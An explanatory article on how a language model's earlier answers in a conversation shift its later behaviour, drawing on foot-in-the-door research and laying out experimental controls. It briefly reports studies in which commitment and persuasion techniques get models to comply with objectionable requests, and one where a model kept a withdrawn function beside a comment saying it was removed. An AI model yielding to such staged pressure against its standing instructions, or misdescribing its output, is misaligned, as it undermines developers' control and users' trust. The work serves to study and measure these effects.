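# Progressive commitment in staged prompts: how earlier answers change a language model's later behaviour, and how the change is measured

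## What staged prompts and conditional gates are

A staged prompt is a set of instructions or questions that someone gives a language model in order, so that later steps build on the model's earlier answers. People use them, for example, to break a long job into parts or to check one part before starting the next. Many contain conditional gates, which are steps of the form "if you answered yes, go on to question two" that make the next step depend on the model's own answer. Progressive commitment occurs when what a model has already agreed to, said or done in a conversation makes a later response more likely. If the effect is real and large, single-question tests will not accurately predict how a model behaves at the end of a sequence. Psychologists have studied a similar effect in people since 1966, and many experiments on language models use designs from that research.

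### Turns, transcripts and the context window

A turn is one user message and the model's reply. The transcript is the record of all the turns so far, with each message labelled to show who wrote it. A system prompt usually comes before the transcript. It contains instructions from the application's developer, and the user often never sees it. OpenAI gives system and developer instructions precedence over user instructions.

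All of this text has to fit in the context window, which Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's current models have windows of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

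A chat model keeps no running state between replies. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the application sends the earlier messages, including the model's replies, followed by the new message. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its servers so that the developer sends only an identifier, but the model still receives the earlier text as input, and OpenAI still bills for it. In effect, the model processes the whole transcript before every reply. Its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change during the conversation.

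A "commitment" by a chat model is text in the transcript. When a model replies "yes, I accept that definition", the "yes" is stored only in the transcript, not in the model, and it affects the next reply as any other text there does. Deleting that turn before sending the next request removes the commitment. A developer can also write a "yes" that the model never produced, since messages labelled as the model's own are only "presumed" to come from it, in OpenAI's wording.

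When a conversation nears the limit of the window, some applications ask the model for a summary and continue from that, so an early "yes" remains in the window only if the summary includes it. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest turns instead. Others save notes and insert them at the start of later conversations, so a new chat may already contain information from earlier ones. Many models also write out hidden reasoning before they answer. Anthropic keeps that reasoning in the window by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, but strips it from earlier turns for older Opus models and all Haiku models. Two models with the same visible conversation may therefore have different records of why they said yes.

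### An example with three gates

Suppose a company uses a staged prompt to have a model sort the clauses in its supplier contracts. Step one asks the model whether it accepts a definition: a clause allows "termination for convenience" if it lets a party end the contract without giving a reason. If the model accepts the definition, step two shows it a clause, "The customer may end this agreement on thirty days' written notice", and asks whether the clause fits the definition. If the model answers "yes", step three tells it to mark the clause for a lawyer and write a one-line note saying why. The conditions for reaching steps two and three are conditional gates. If the model answers "no" at the first gate, the sequence should stop or move to another branch where the model proposes a better definition.

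The company can put all three steps in one message or spread them over three turns. In a single message, the model has step three in its context window while it answers step one. Its later answers still depend on its earlier ones, because the window also includes the reply in progress. Over three turns, the user can hold back the last step until the model has answered the first two. This is closer to the experiments on people, in which someone who grants a small favour does not know that a bigger request is coming.

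In this example, the model mostly follows instructions, sorting clauses by the definition it was given. Progressive commitment would show up, if anywhere, on a harder clause, such as "The customer may end this agreement on thirty days' notice if its business needs change." A change in business needs is arguably a reason, which would put the clause outside the definition. If the model put this clause under termination for convenience more often after saying "yes, I accept" than when the user stated the definition without asking for agreement, the difference would be a candidate for progressive commitment, because the model has the same information about the task in both cases.

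Drift is a wider term for any change in a model's answers or actions as a conversation grows. For example, Anthropic reports that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens rises. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe or want. It can occur in the first reply, before the model has committed to anything.

### Who decides whether a gate opens

In the contract example, the model checks its own gates. It answers, compares its answer with the condition, and either continues or stops. But it can answer "no" at step two and then write the note to the lawyer anyway. Anyone counting completed notes would record this as a success, even though the model should have stopped.

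The alternative is to let outside software run the gates. A program reads the model's answer, checks it for a "yes", and only then sends the next step, so the model never sees the condition. This makes experiments much cleaner, because the program logs which path each conversation took and can ask the same final question, word for word, in every conversation that reaches it.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) describes a system in which software controls the stages of a dialogue. Mahjabin and Baten recruited 400 people, half of whom talked with GPT-4.1 about intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong. In three stages, these participants recalled and explained the idea, applied it to given scenarios, and then invented new scenarios. A timer in the participant's browser ran for 240 seconds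 per stage, after which the participant could move on or keep talking. With each message, the browser sent the server the full conversation and a stage label. The server put the system prompt for that stage in front of the conversation and passed both to the model, which did not track the time or the stage.

By the definition above, this is a staged prompt without a strict conditional gate, since a clock and a click open each stage whatever the model answers. It also provides no evidence about commitment in models, because Mahjabin and Baten measured the people, whose humility scores rose by 0.19 points more than the control group's on a seven-point scale and were still up by the same margin two weeks later. Even if they had measured the model, a change in its replies could have come from the new instructions in each stage's system prompt. The design still shows how one stage can affect the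 next. The instructions specific to stage one are gone by stage two, so anything that carries over must do so through the transcript.

### The foot-in-the-door experiments

*Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) introduced experimental psychology to the idea that agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. Freedman and Fraser called making the small request first the foot-in-the-door technique.

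For their first experiment, Freedman and Fraser telephoned 156 women in Palo Alto, California, chosen at random from the directory. The large request was to let five or six men from a consumers' organisation into the woman's home for two hours to count and classify her household products. One group heard only this request. Another group had, three days earlier, answered a few questions about the soap they used. Two more groups tested whether acquaintance with the caller was enough on its own. In one, the women agreed to answer the questions but the caller never asked them, and in the other the caller only described the organisation.

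In the second experiment, experimenters went door to door. Their large request was that residents put up a big, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard, where it would hide much of the house. Two weeks earlier, different experimenters had asked four of the five groups to do something small, either display a little sign or sign a petition. The sign or petition was about safe driving or keeping California beautiful.

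| Experiment | First contact | Agreed to the large request |
|---|---|---|
| Household products | None | about 22% |
| Household products | Heard about the organisation | 27.8% |
| Household products | Agreed to answer questions, never asked them | 33.3% |
| Household products | Asked to answer questions, which the caller then put to those who agreed | 52.8% |
| Yard sign | None | 16.7% |
| Yard sign | Petition, keeping California beautiful | 47.4% |
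| Yard sign | Small sign, keeping California beautiful | 47.6% |
| Yard sign | Petition, safe driving | 47.8% |
| Yard sign | Small sign, safe driving | 76.0% |

The groups in the yard-sign experiment were small, between 19 and 25 people each, but the gaps between them were large, and they appeared even when the first request concerned another cause and came from another person. Dolinski (2016) notes in *Techniques of Social Influence* that neither of the two extra groups in the 1966 telephone experiment complied significantly more often than the control group. This makes the results harder to apply directly to conditional gates. Answering a gate whose only question is "do you accept this definition?" looks a lot like agreeing to a survey that never takes place, which had little effect in the telephone experiment. Applying the definition to a clause is closer to answering the survey questions.

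A second complication, noted in Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of the 1966 paper, is that the percentages include everyone the experimenters first approached, whether or not they agreed to the small request. In the telephone experiment, only about two thirds of the women agreed to the soap questions (Dolinski's retelling has "the vast majority"), and none of those who refused later agreed to the visit. The rate among those who did agree must therefore have been near 80%. Comparing that figure with the control group's 22% would be a mistake, because people who say yes to one stranger on the telephone are probably readier than most to say yes to the next. Counting everyone avoids this problem. Freedman and Fraser did not report how many people agreed to the small request in the yard-sign experiment, so although it is the textbook example of one yes leading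 to another, it strictly shows only the effect of having been asked.

Later experiments found smaller effects. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) pooled the literature and found a correlation of r = .17 between receiving the small request first and complying with the large one, even under the best conditions. It found .15 for door-in-the-face, the reverse technique, in which a smaller request follows a refused large one. When the two groups are equal in size and half of all the people comply, r is the difference between the two compliance rates, so .17 means a gap of 17 percentage points, or about 58% against 42%. On the same scale, the effect is roughly .32 for the soap-question group and roughly .59 for the best yard-sign group. The paper also found that the small-request-first technique needed a prosocial topic, and that the delay between requests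 made no difference but an incentive attached to the first request did.

In *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 it worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. They add that no later study has matched the effect size found in 1966. This may be because fewer people now let strangers into their homes to count household products. The technique can also work without a human voice. In the experiment reported in *Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001), 1,008 people received invitations to a charity's website, and those who saw a petition page before the donation page complied more often with the request to donate.

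The human experiment most similar to a chain of gates is a French street study from 2013 that Dolinski describes. A young woman asked men walking alone to take home a 45-question survey on eating habits, and 30% agreed. When she first asked eight quick questions about odd jobs that nearly everyone answers with "no", 60% agreed. When nearly everyone answers the eight questions with "yes", over 83% agreed. Dolinski objects that the researchers reported only who agreed to take the survey, not who filled it in. Dolinski also objects that they had no group with open questions, so it remains unclear whether a run of "no" answers reduces compliance.

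### Why it works on people

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Freedman and Fraser's suggestion grew into the self-perception account, which holds that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, so someone who has helped once without outside pressure comes to think of themselves as helpful and acts accordingly. Payment should prevent this, because it gives people another explanation for the first favour, and it did in a 1979 experiment that Dolinski reports. Of the people who heard only the large request, 45% agreed to a long interview, compared with 64.3% after an unpaid short interview and 33.3% after a paid one. But when Gorassini and Olson measured self-image and compliance in the same people in 1995, those who had begun to see themselves as more altruistic did not comply more. Dillard and colleagues had already judged the theory seriously flawed, partly because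 it predicts that a more effortful first favour will produce a bigger effect, and this did not happen.

The rival explanation is that people want to be consistent, which Robert Cialdini and two colleagues tested in 1995. Among people who scored high on a questionnaire on how much they value consistency, 66% complied when a small request came first and 50% when it didn't. Among low scorers, the small request made no real difference (68% against 71%).

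Dolinski objects to the standard self-perception explanation because of the gap between the two requests. In two weeks a person hears dozens of other requests, grants some and refuses others, and it is hard to see why the experimenter's small sign should outweigh them all. He suggests that the inference happens later, when the second request arrives and the person looks back for something similar. A conversation with a chat model has no two-week gap, and the model processes the earlier turns before every reply. The effect still may not carry over to models, and Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, argues that researchers have to settle the question separately for each human regularity and each model.

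## Why an earlier answer might change a later one

A person who grants a small favour may go on to grant a bigger one out of self-image or a wish to be consistent. A language model might do something similar for reasons that have little to do with either. In the contract example, the harder clause lets a customer leave "if its business needs change". If a model puts this clause under termination for convenience more often after accepting the definition and sorting an easy clause, there are at least five possible explanations, and only some of them involve commitment.

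### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is that the earlier exchange contained useful information. A model that has already classified an easy clause has a worked example in its context window, and perhaps some reasoning about what counts as giving a reason. If that helps it judge the harder clause better, the change is what the company wanted.

The model may also continue because the prompt tells it to. "If you answered yes, go on to step three" is an instruction, and developers train chat models to follow instructions. A model that says "yes" and then writes the note to the lawyer has done what the user asked.

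Models also learn from examples in their context, an ability called in-context learning. A model shown three questions with rhyming answers will probably rhyme its fourth answer. The model's own replies are examples too, so after several replies of "yes, it fits", pattern continuation makes another one more likely, whatever the next clause contains.

A model may also follow through on an earlier answer because, in the text it was trained to predict, people often do what they said they would do. If so, the effect should depend on what the earlier reply meant, and one explicit promise should change later behaviour more than ten replies that merely look alike. Pattern continuation, by contrast, needs no promise and should grow stronger with the number of examples.

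Finally, earlier instructions may lose influence as the transcript grows. Suppose the company's system prompt told the model to leave doubtful clauses unmarked. With each turn, that instruction becomes a smaller part of the text and sits further from the current question. If this weakens its effect, the model will mark more doubtful clauses late in a conversation, even if it never agreed to anything.

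### What each explanation predicts

An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by changing the conversation in four ways: putting the earlier question, its answer and the target request into one user message; attributing the earlier reply to someone else; replacing the earlier turn with one of equal length on an unrelated topic; or withdrawing the gate just before the target request. The table gives the expected change in the effect.

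| Explanation | Same content in one message | Earlier reply credited to someone else | Earlier turn on an unrelated topic | Gate instruction withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful information | No change | Little change if the source is equally credible | Disappears | No change |
| Obedience to the gate | No change | Disappears if the gate says "if you answered yes" | No change if the answer still meets the condition | Disappears |
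| Pattern continuation | Weaker | Weaker | Survives if the replies have the same form | No change |
| Keeping one's word | Weaker, unless the message says that the model agreed | Disappears | Mostly disappears | Survives, unless the user also releases the model from its answer |
| Fading instructions | Weaker if the text is shorter | No change | No change | No change |

These predictions are less exact than they look in a table. In the yard-sign experiment, for instance, agreeing to help one cause made people more willing to help another, so a habit the model copied from people might persist when the topic changes.

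*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes some evidence on the one-message test. In earlier work, Laban and colleagues revealed the details of maths problems over several turns instead of all at once, and performance dropped substantially across 15 models. They attributed the drop mostly to the models guessing at missing details and attempting a final answer too early. Differences in useful information cannot fully explain the drop, because the models ended up with the same facts either way.

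There is less evidence on withdrawal. *Lost with a Map* (2026) reports experiments in which a conversation replaced an old value with a new one. The original mention of the old value still had a measurable influence several turns later, although this does not mean that the models went back to using it. A withdrawn gate might also continue to have an influence, in which case an effect that persisted after withdrawal would not completely rule out obedience.

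### Do models imitate their own earlier replies?

An earlier answer can change a later one, at least when the model is asked the same question again. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this by writing wrong answers into transcripts as if the model had given them, then repeating the question. The models mostly moved towards the planted answer, whereas a person asked the same question six times would probably suspect that the first answer was wrong. In three small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), accuracy fell by 10–42% after one planted mistake and by 24–62% after five. The researchers picked the mistakes at random from the wrong options, so they were not just errors the models would have made anyway. In another test, seven models answered graduate-level science questions with four options each, after ten copies of a mistake had been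 planted. The planted answer made up between 75% and 99% of their wrong answers, compared with about a third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options.

If the model is continuing a pattern, the effect should grow with the number of examples. But more turns also mean more text, so fading could produce a similar decline. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the two explanations with a task that needed almost no thought. Each turn gave a word, and the model had to look up the word's number in a list and add it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as they added errors. Length had almost no effect on very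 large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

In this task, Qwen3 models that wrote out hidden reasoning first were unaffected by earlier answers, even when all of those answers were wrong. This protection does not seem to be general. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers, but Nam and colleagues found that its replies became much less varied after it saw its own earlier ones. In 50 attempts at a typical user question, it gave about 49 different replies, but only about 8 when five copies of one of its own replies came first.

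*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that earlier replies affect later ones simply by misleading the model. Failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20% across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks, and the new attempts contained errors with a similar structure. Neither external feedback nor a successful check by the model itself eliminated the effect. If the earlier replies were only misleading information, their effect should disappear once the model has good reason to think they are wrong.

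Earlier replies can also affect later ones in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues took real conversations and replaced each of the model's past replies with a one-sentence summary. A judge model often rated the new responses as good as or better than those based on the full transcript. In one conversation, a user asked for code that plotted data with a different method. The model carried over a setting from the old method, which caused a bug. Without its previous reply in context, it wrote correct code.

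A gate, however, may leave only a single "yes" in the transcript, and the results for that case are messier. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) wrote "Yes" or "No" into the transcript as the model's answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and then measured the model's answer to a different question about chess. The two versions of the conversation differed by one token. Across 22 open-weight models, changing that token shifted the probability of a second "yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average, except in one very small model, where the shift was 71 points.

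In the three base models, which are text predictors not yet trained as assistants, an earlier "yes" usually made the next "yes" more likely, as we would expect if models just continued the pattern. But in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, this happened in fewer than half of the question pairs. In one of those models, changing the system prompt from a survey respondent's role to a helpful assistant's raised that share from 12% to 81%.

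Some of these opposite shifts are sensible, since anyone who calls chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. The model could be using its earlier answer as useful information, or keeping its answers consistent. But Armstrong also found that most of the effect depended on one pattern of internal activity, shared across topics as different as foods and social groups. Removing this pattern left at most 17% of the effect. The pattern looks more like a general record of having said "yes" than a set of conclusions about chess, although it affected answers to later questions in different ways.

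### Whose answer it was, and what it was about

If a model is continuing a pattern or keeping its word, the effect should be weaker when the earlier reply belongs to someone else. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities and then let it reconsider. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when they hid it. The difference disappeared when they told the model that the first answer came from another model. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, traced a related effect to the word "your" and found that the effect was much weaker in newer models.

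Nam and colleagues found that, on controversial claims, models switched sides in 28% of responses when the opposite view was presented as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when it was presented as the user's. On maths and coding problems, however, a wrong suggestion from the user did at least as much harm as the model's own mistakes.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret their result as a drive for self-consistency. They argue against plain copying because the model changed a planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time on a trivial question about which of two numbers was even. This rules out blind copying but not pattern continuation, because strong evidence can overcome the pull to continue a pattern. The dependence on authorship doesn't rule out pattern continuation either, because patterns can belong to a speaker. In an experiment in *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), models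 took over one side of a written dialogue and adapted their style to the particular speaker they had replaced.

The unrelated-topic test can be misleading. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how often a refusal followed a refusal and how often a non-refusal followed a non-refusal. If history made no difference, the two probabilities would add to 1. When neighbouring questions were similar, the sums were 1.57 and 1.59 on two sets of questions designed to test refusals. Shuffling the questions removed most of the carryover.

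But similar questions tend to get similar answers with or without a history. The researchers therefore also ran a version with Llama 3.1 8B that compared replies to the same question after different histories. In that version, the sums for the two refusal sets were only 1.17 and 1.05. These figures cover one model and a restricted pool of questions, so the comparison is rough, but much of the apparent persistence may have come from the questions rather than the history.

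### The "parahuman" reading

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model follows through on an earlier answer much as a person keeps their word. They tested seven persuasion techniques, and getting an easier request granted first was among the most effective. They call this susceptibility "parahuman" because models respond to social pressure as people do, though they do not credit models with subjective experience or understanding. They think models learn to follow through on commitments, defer to experts and return favours from training text in which people do so, and that human raters then strengthen these patterns by rewarding replies that seem polite and cooperative. They consider this the most plausible account but say they "don't know exactly why" persuasion works.

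"Parahuman" is a good description of the model's resemblance to people, but that resemblance could have several causes. In the paper's commitment example, the comparison conversation contains only the target request, while the other also contains a full answer to a closely related question. The useful information in that answer and the model's tendency to continue a pattern could each increase compliance, without any social habit of staying consistent. To isolate the habit, an experimenter would have to keep the related answer in the context but attribute it to someone else.

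Jordan found that refusing a large request made some model families more likely to grant a smaller one and others less likely. This is also hard to explain as a habit learned from human text, because the large developers all train on enormous amounts of such text and the habit should therefore have the same direction in all their models. Differences in later training could explain the result, but the direction of the effect would then depend on each developer's choices. Later training also does not simply strengthen consistency. In all three of Armstrong's matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned version had fewer question pairs in which the first answer pulled the second toward it. In Mistral 7B the share fell from 93% to 48%.

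### Consistency with the model's last turn

Jordan offers a narrower reading of the door-in-the-face results, in which the model keeps following the policy it stated in its previous turn. Its next answer then depends on what that policy covers. Suppose a model refuses to rank every bank in a country, saying that no objective ranking exists. That refusal doesn't cover a request for a tentative opinion about one bank, so the model can answer without contradicting itself. If it had refused to write a set of instructions, the refusal would also cover a request for a shorter set, and the model would probably refuse again.

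Applied to gates, this suggests that a "yes" to a definition should carry over to clauses the definition covers, but not to other requests that follow. This prediction is more precise than a general tendency towards consistency, and an experimenter could test it by varying what the first "yes" was about. Jordan calls it "one plausible explanation" and also describes a separate effect of having refused anything at all, which differs between model families.

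This reading does not establish why a model would stick to its last stated policy. The model could be continuing a pattern or reproducing the human habit of keeping one's word. The earlier answer might also provide useful information, since a refusal often states a reason that the model can apply to the next request.

### Why compliance rates and self-reports cannot settle it

Suppose a model complies with a target request 30% of the time as a cold request and 60% of the time after two gates. Any of the five explanations could account for that rise. Running more conversations would give a more precise estimate of the 30-point difference but wouldn't show what caused it. A difference of zero would also be ambiguous, because two influences can cancel out. In Jordan's experiment, a harmless warm-up turn lowered compliance in all nine models, so a gate that raised compliance by the same amount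 would appear to have no effect.

A model's explanation of why it complied is weak evidence of the cause. The model generates the explanation from the same transcript and has learned how people explain themselves, so it could easily write "I had already agreed" whether or not the agreement made any difference. A model could also recognise a persuasion tactic without mentioning it, so we can't conclude much from the fact that none of the 5,400 replies in Jordan's main door-in-the-face condition mentions one. In the tests by Meincke and colleagues, hidden reasoning sometimes did mention the tactic ("The user is trying to butter me up"), but flattery still raised compliance on average.

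A model's reasoning can at least suggest what to test. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the Qwen3 models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which might explain why earlier errors did not affect these models. They then deleted earlier turns from the context of models that answered without hidden reasoning, and past errors did less harm.

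## How to tell a change in behaviour from instruction following

To measure progressive commitment, an experimenter compares a model's responses to the same request with and without the earlier steps. Call the target request x, the earlier part of the conversation c and the response y. Then p(y | x) is the probability of each possible response to a cold request, and p(y | x, c) is the probability of each response when the same request follows the earlier turns. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this notation to define belief shifts in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. For compliance, the effect is a single number:

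effect = p(comply | x, c) − p(comply | x)

In the contract example, x is the question of whether to mark the harder clause, and c contains the definition, the easy clause and the model's two "yes" answers. If the model marks the harder clause in 30% of fresh conversations and 42% of gated ones, the effect is 12 percentage points.

Estimating these probabilities requires many replies. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, a study of how often models give up an answer when a user objects, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) drew 20 replies to each question in each condition. They point out that if a model gives up its answer in 20% of its replies, its single most likely reply still keeps the answer. A test that used only the most likely reply would record a rate of 0%.

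An effect is also hard to see when the rate is near 0% or 100%. Armstrong therefore measured changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". On that scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about 18 times as large as a rise from 50% to 51%.

### Why a difference is not enough

Almost any earlier text can change a model's answers. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports a test of 19 model configurations that answered moral questions about healthcare, either one after another in the same session or each in a separate conversation. Of 130 comparisons, 72% showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. No model's answers moved in a consistent direction across the questions. The earlier questions changed the answers, but this doesn't mean that the models had committed themselves to anything.

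A staged prompt also differs from a cold request in several ways at once, so it is easy to attribute a change in behaviour to the wrong difference. Gupta and colleagues found this problem in SycEval, a benchmark that scripts objections to a model's answers. SycEval had reported that models give way more often when the user objects before they answer than after, and had attributed this to timing. But in the two mildest of its four kinds of objection, only the early version named a specific alternative answer.

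Gupta and colleagues tested the missing condition, a late objection that names an answer. Naming one raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both early and late objections named an answer, models gave way less often to the early ones in three of the five tests, reversing the original timing effect. These results show that SycEval's comparison could not isolate timing. They don't show how much of its original gap came from naming an answer, because SycEval used commercial models and these tests used small open-weight ones.

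The gated contract prompt differs from its cold request in more ways than SycEval's two objections differed from each other. It adds facts, extra turns, the model's own "yes" and the rule about what to do next, and each addition needs its own comparison.

### Five further tests

An effect is better evidence of commitment if it is larger than the effect of the same content without gates. It should also persist after the gate instruction is removed, extend to questions the gates did not cover, appear in the model's actions as well as its statements, and override a standing instruction.

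**The same content without gates.** How content is delivered can matter a great deal even without gates. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found that performance dropped by an average of 39% when models received an instruction piece by piece. When models received all the pieces in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance on average.

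In a follow-up with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the researchers added a final turn that repeated all the pieces, so the last message contained everything the models needed. Scores recovered somewhat but stayed 14 and 18 points below the one-message versions. A gated prompt could likewise differ from a one-message prompt just because it is spread over several turns, so the experimenter also needs an ungated version with the same number of turns. This version has to use the same model and task as the gated one, because *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found that the size of the loss varied widely between combinations of model and task.

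One test is to withdraw the gate, the rule that a yes leads to the next step. Just before the target request, the user could write, "Ignore the rule about moving on after a yes. Should I mark this clause?" The model's earlier answers remain in the transcript, but no rule connects them to the next step. If those answers still affect the model's behaviour, it is less likely that the model is only following the rule.

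A model can keep following an instruction after the user withdraws it, as Zhu (2026) found with programming tasks in *Dead text or binding clause?* The user asked for several extra, empty functions, moved on to unrelated matters, and then withdrew one of the requests. Qwen3-8B still included the withdrawn function in 1.1% of its programs when the user had made two such requests, and in 40.3% when the user had made eight. For two stronger models, the rate stayed near zero.

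The models in this experiment wrote only one program, after the withdrawal, so they had never agreed to the withdrawn request or acted on it. A gate instruction could likewise keep affecting a model's behaviour after the user withdraws it, even if the model never committed to anything. The withdrawal test therefore needs a control in which the user states the gate and withdraws it, but the model never answers the gate question.

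The company could ask a question that no gate covers, such as one about a clause on price increases. A change in that answer could not be instruction following, because no instruction linked it to the earlier "yes". The new question should also look different from the old ones, or the model may continue a run of similar replies.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) describes one way to separate the effect of an answer's content from the effect of its letter. After earlier turns had pushed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, the experimenters moved that answer to a different letter. On two sets of questions, responses gave the old letter 22.8% and 11.8% of the time, about as often as chance would predict. They gave the wrong answer under its new letter 54.8% and 59.8% of the time, so the earlier turns had steered responses towards the answer's content rather than its letter.

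If the effect spread to questions outside the topic, that would be evidence against instruction following. An effect that stays within the topic would not be evidence for instruction following, because it could still be the narrow kind of commitment that Jordan suggests.

A model can write "yes, this clause fits" and then leave the clause unmarked. To measure actions as well as statements, the experimenter can give the model a tool for marking clauses and record whether it uses it, much as Geng and colleagues measured stated views and tool choices separately. Zhu checked for the withdrawn function in the program itself rather than in the model's description of it. Occasionally the function was still there, next to a comment that it had been removed.

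**A standing instruction.** The system prompt described earlier tells the model to leave doubtful clauses unmarked. If the model obeys this in a fresh conversation but marks the harder clause after two gates, something in the conversation has outweighed the instruction. This would be the most serious of the five results for a company that relies on its system prompt. It still wouldn't identify the cause, because the gate is also an instruction, and the standing instruction may have lost influence as the transcript grew. An ungated conversation of the same length would help separate these explanations.

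The standing instruction also has to stay in the same place in every version of the prompt. Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction to reply with a single letter from the user's objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, Qwen2.5-3B then gave in to the objection 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The smaller shift could be chance, but the difference between the models was statistically significant. Because the wording had also changed slightly, the researchers ran another experiment in which they moved an identical sentence. One of two models gave in 5.1 points less often, and the other hardly changed.

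### Comparison arms

A full experiment on gates needs six versions of the conversation, called arms, that all end with the same target request, word for word.

| Arm | What the model receives besides the target request | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Cold request | Nothing | That the model would have complied as often anyway |
| Warm-up turn | A harmless question on the same topic, which the model answers | That any earlier exchange on the topic has the same effect |
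| Unrelated prior turn | A harmless question on another topic, which the model answers | That any earlier exchange at all has the same effect |
| Same content in one message | The definition, the clauses and the earlier conclusions, in the same message as the target request | That the information alone has the same effect |
| Same questions without the "if" | Every step in order, with the model's answers but no conditions | That answering the questions has the same effect without gates |
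| Full gated sequence | Every step in order, with the model's answers and the conditions | This is the arm under test |

The difference between the gated sequence and the same questions without the "if" measures the effect of the "if" conditions. The difference between the questions without the "if" and the one-message version measures the effect of working through the steps over several turns. For the second comparison to work, the one-message version should state the earlier conclusions as facts and ask only for the final answer. Otherwise the model may answer the earlier questions at the start of its reply, and those answers could influence the rest of it.

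Harmless earlier turns can change a reply by themselves. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same request twice, once alone and once after several related requests, and a judge model chose the better reply. Each request made sense without the others. The reply that came after other requests had a win rate between 34.0% and 48.5% for nine of the ten models tested, and 53.2% for the tenth. GPT-4 had written all the earlier replies, so the models were not reacting to their own words.

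The choice of baseline therefore matters. In Jordan's experiment, measuring against the warm-up turn instead of the cold request would have reversed the conclusion for five of nine models. The experiment also included an unrelated refusal but no unrelated harmless turn, which Jordan names as the missing arm. Without that arm, an experimenter can't separate the effect of refusing something from the effect of changing the subject.

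Small differences in how the prompts are written can spoil a comparison between gated and ungated prompts. Deleting "if you answered yes" also shortens the prompt, so it is better to replace it with a neutral phrase of the same length. Zhu compared the two methods on ten instructions, and they agreed on only six, no better than chance.

The arms may also differ before the gate has any effect if each generates its own answer to step one. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) acknowledges a similar flaw in its baseline. Its instruction variants shared initial responses, but the version without an instruction used a separate set, so comparing the two does not isolate the instruction's effect. An experimenter can avoid this by generating the first answer once, copying that transcript into both arms, and adding the "if" only to the next message.

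To test whether stating a condition affects the model, the condition also has to appear in the prompt. If outside software checks the answers against a hidden rule, a conversation that passes contains exactly the same text as an unchecked conversation in which the model gave the same answers, so the next reply has the same probabilities in both. A hidden check can change only which conversations continue.

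### Conversations that stop at a gate

Gates also make it easy to count the wrong conversations. Suppose a company runs 1,000 gated conversations, each about a different supplier contract. The model passes gate one in 800 of them, passes gate two in 600, and complies with the target request in 360. When the company sends the same 1,000 target requests on their own, the model complies with 300. When the company asks the same questions without the "if", the model complies with 350.

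| Arm (invented numbers) | Complied | Conversations counted | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold request | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Same questions without the "if" | 350 | 1,000 | 35% |
| Gated sequence, every conversation started | 360 | 1,000 | 36% |
| Gated sequence, only those that reached the end | 360 | 600 | 60% |

Comparing the 60% compliance rate in conversations that reached the end with the 30% rate for cold requests can overstate the effect of the gates, because the 600 conversations that reached the end are not a fair sample. A clearly worded contract is more likely to get through both gates, and the model is probably also more likely to comply with a cold request about it. Suppose all 300 of the contracts that produced compliance cold were among the 600 that passed. Compliance in that group would have been 50% without any gates, so selection alone would account for 20 points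 of the 30-point difference.

Intention-to-treat analysis counts every conversation that started, as Freedman and Fraser counted everyone they first approached. Counted this way, the gain is 6 points, from 30% to 36%. Ungated questions already produce 35%, so the gates add only 1 point.

That 1-point gain could easily be chance. If the conversations are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 2 to 10 points for the 6-point gain and about −3 to 5 for the 1-point gain. The company would need about 36,000 conversations per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point. Running the same few contracts repeatedly would not help much. Jordan found that most of the variation in effects came from real differences between requests, so precision depended mainly on how many different requests the experiment included.

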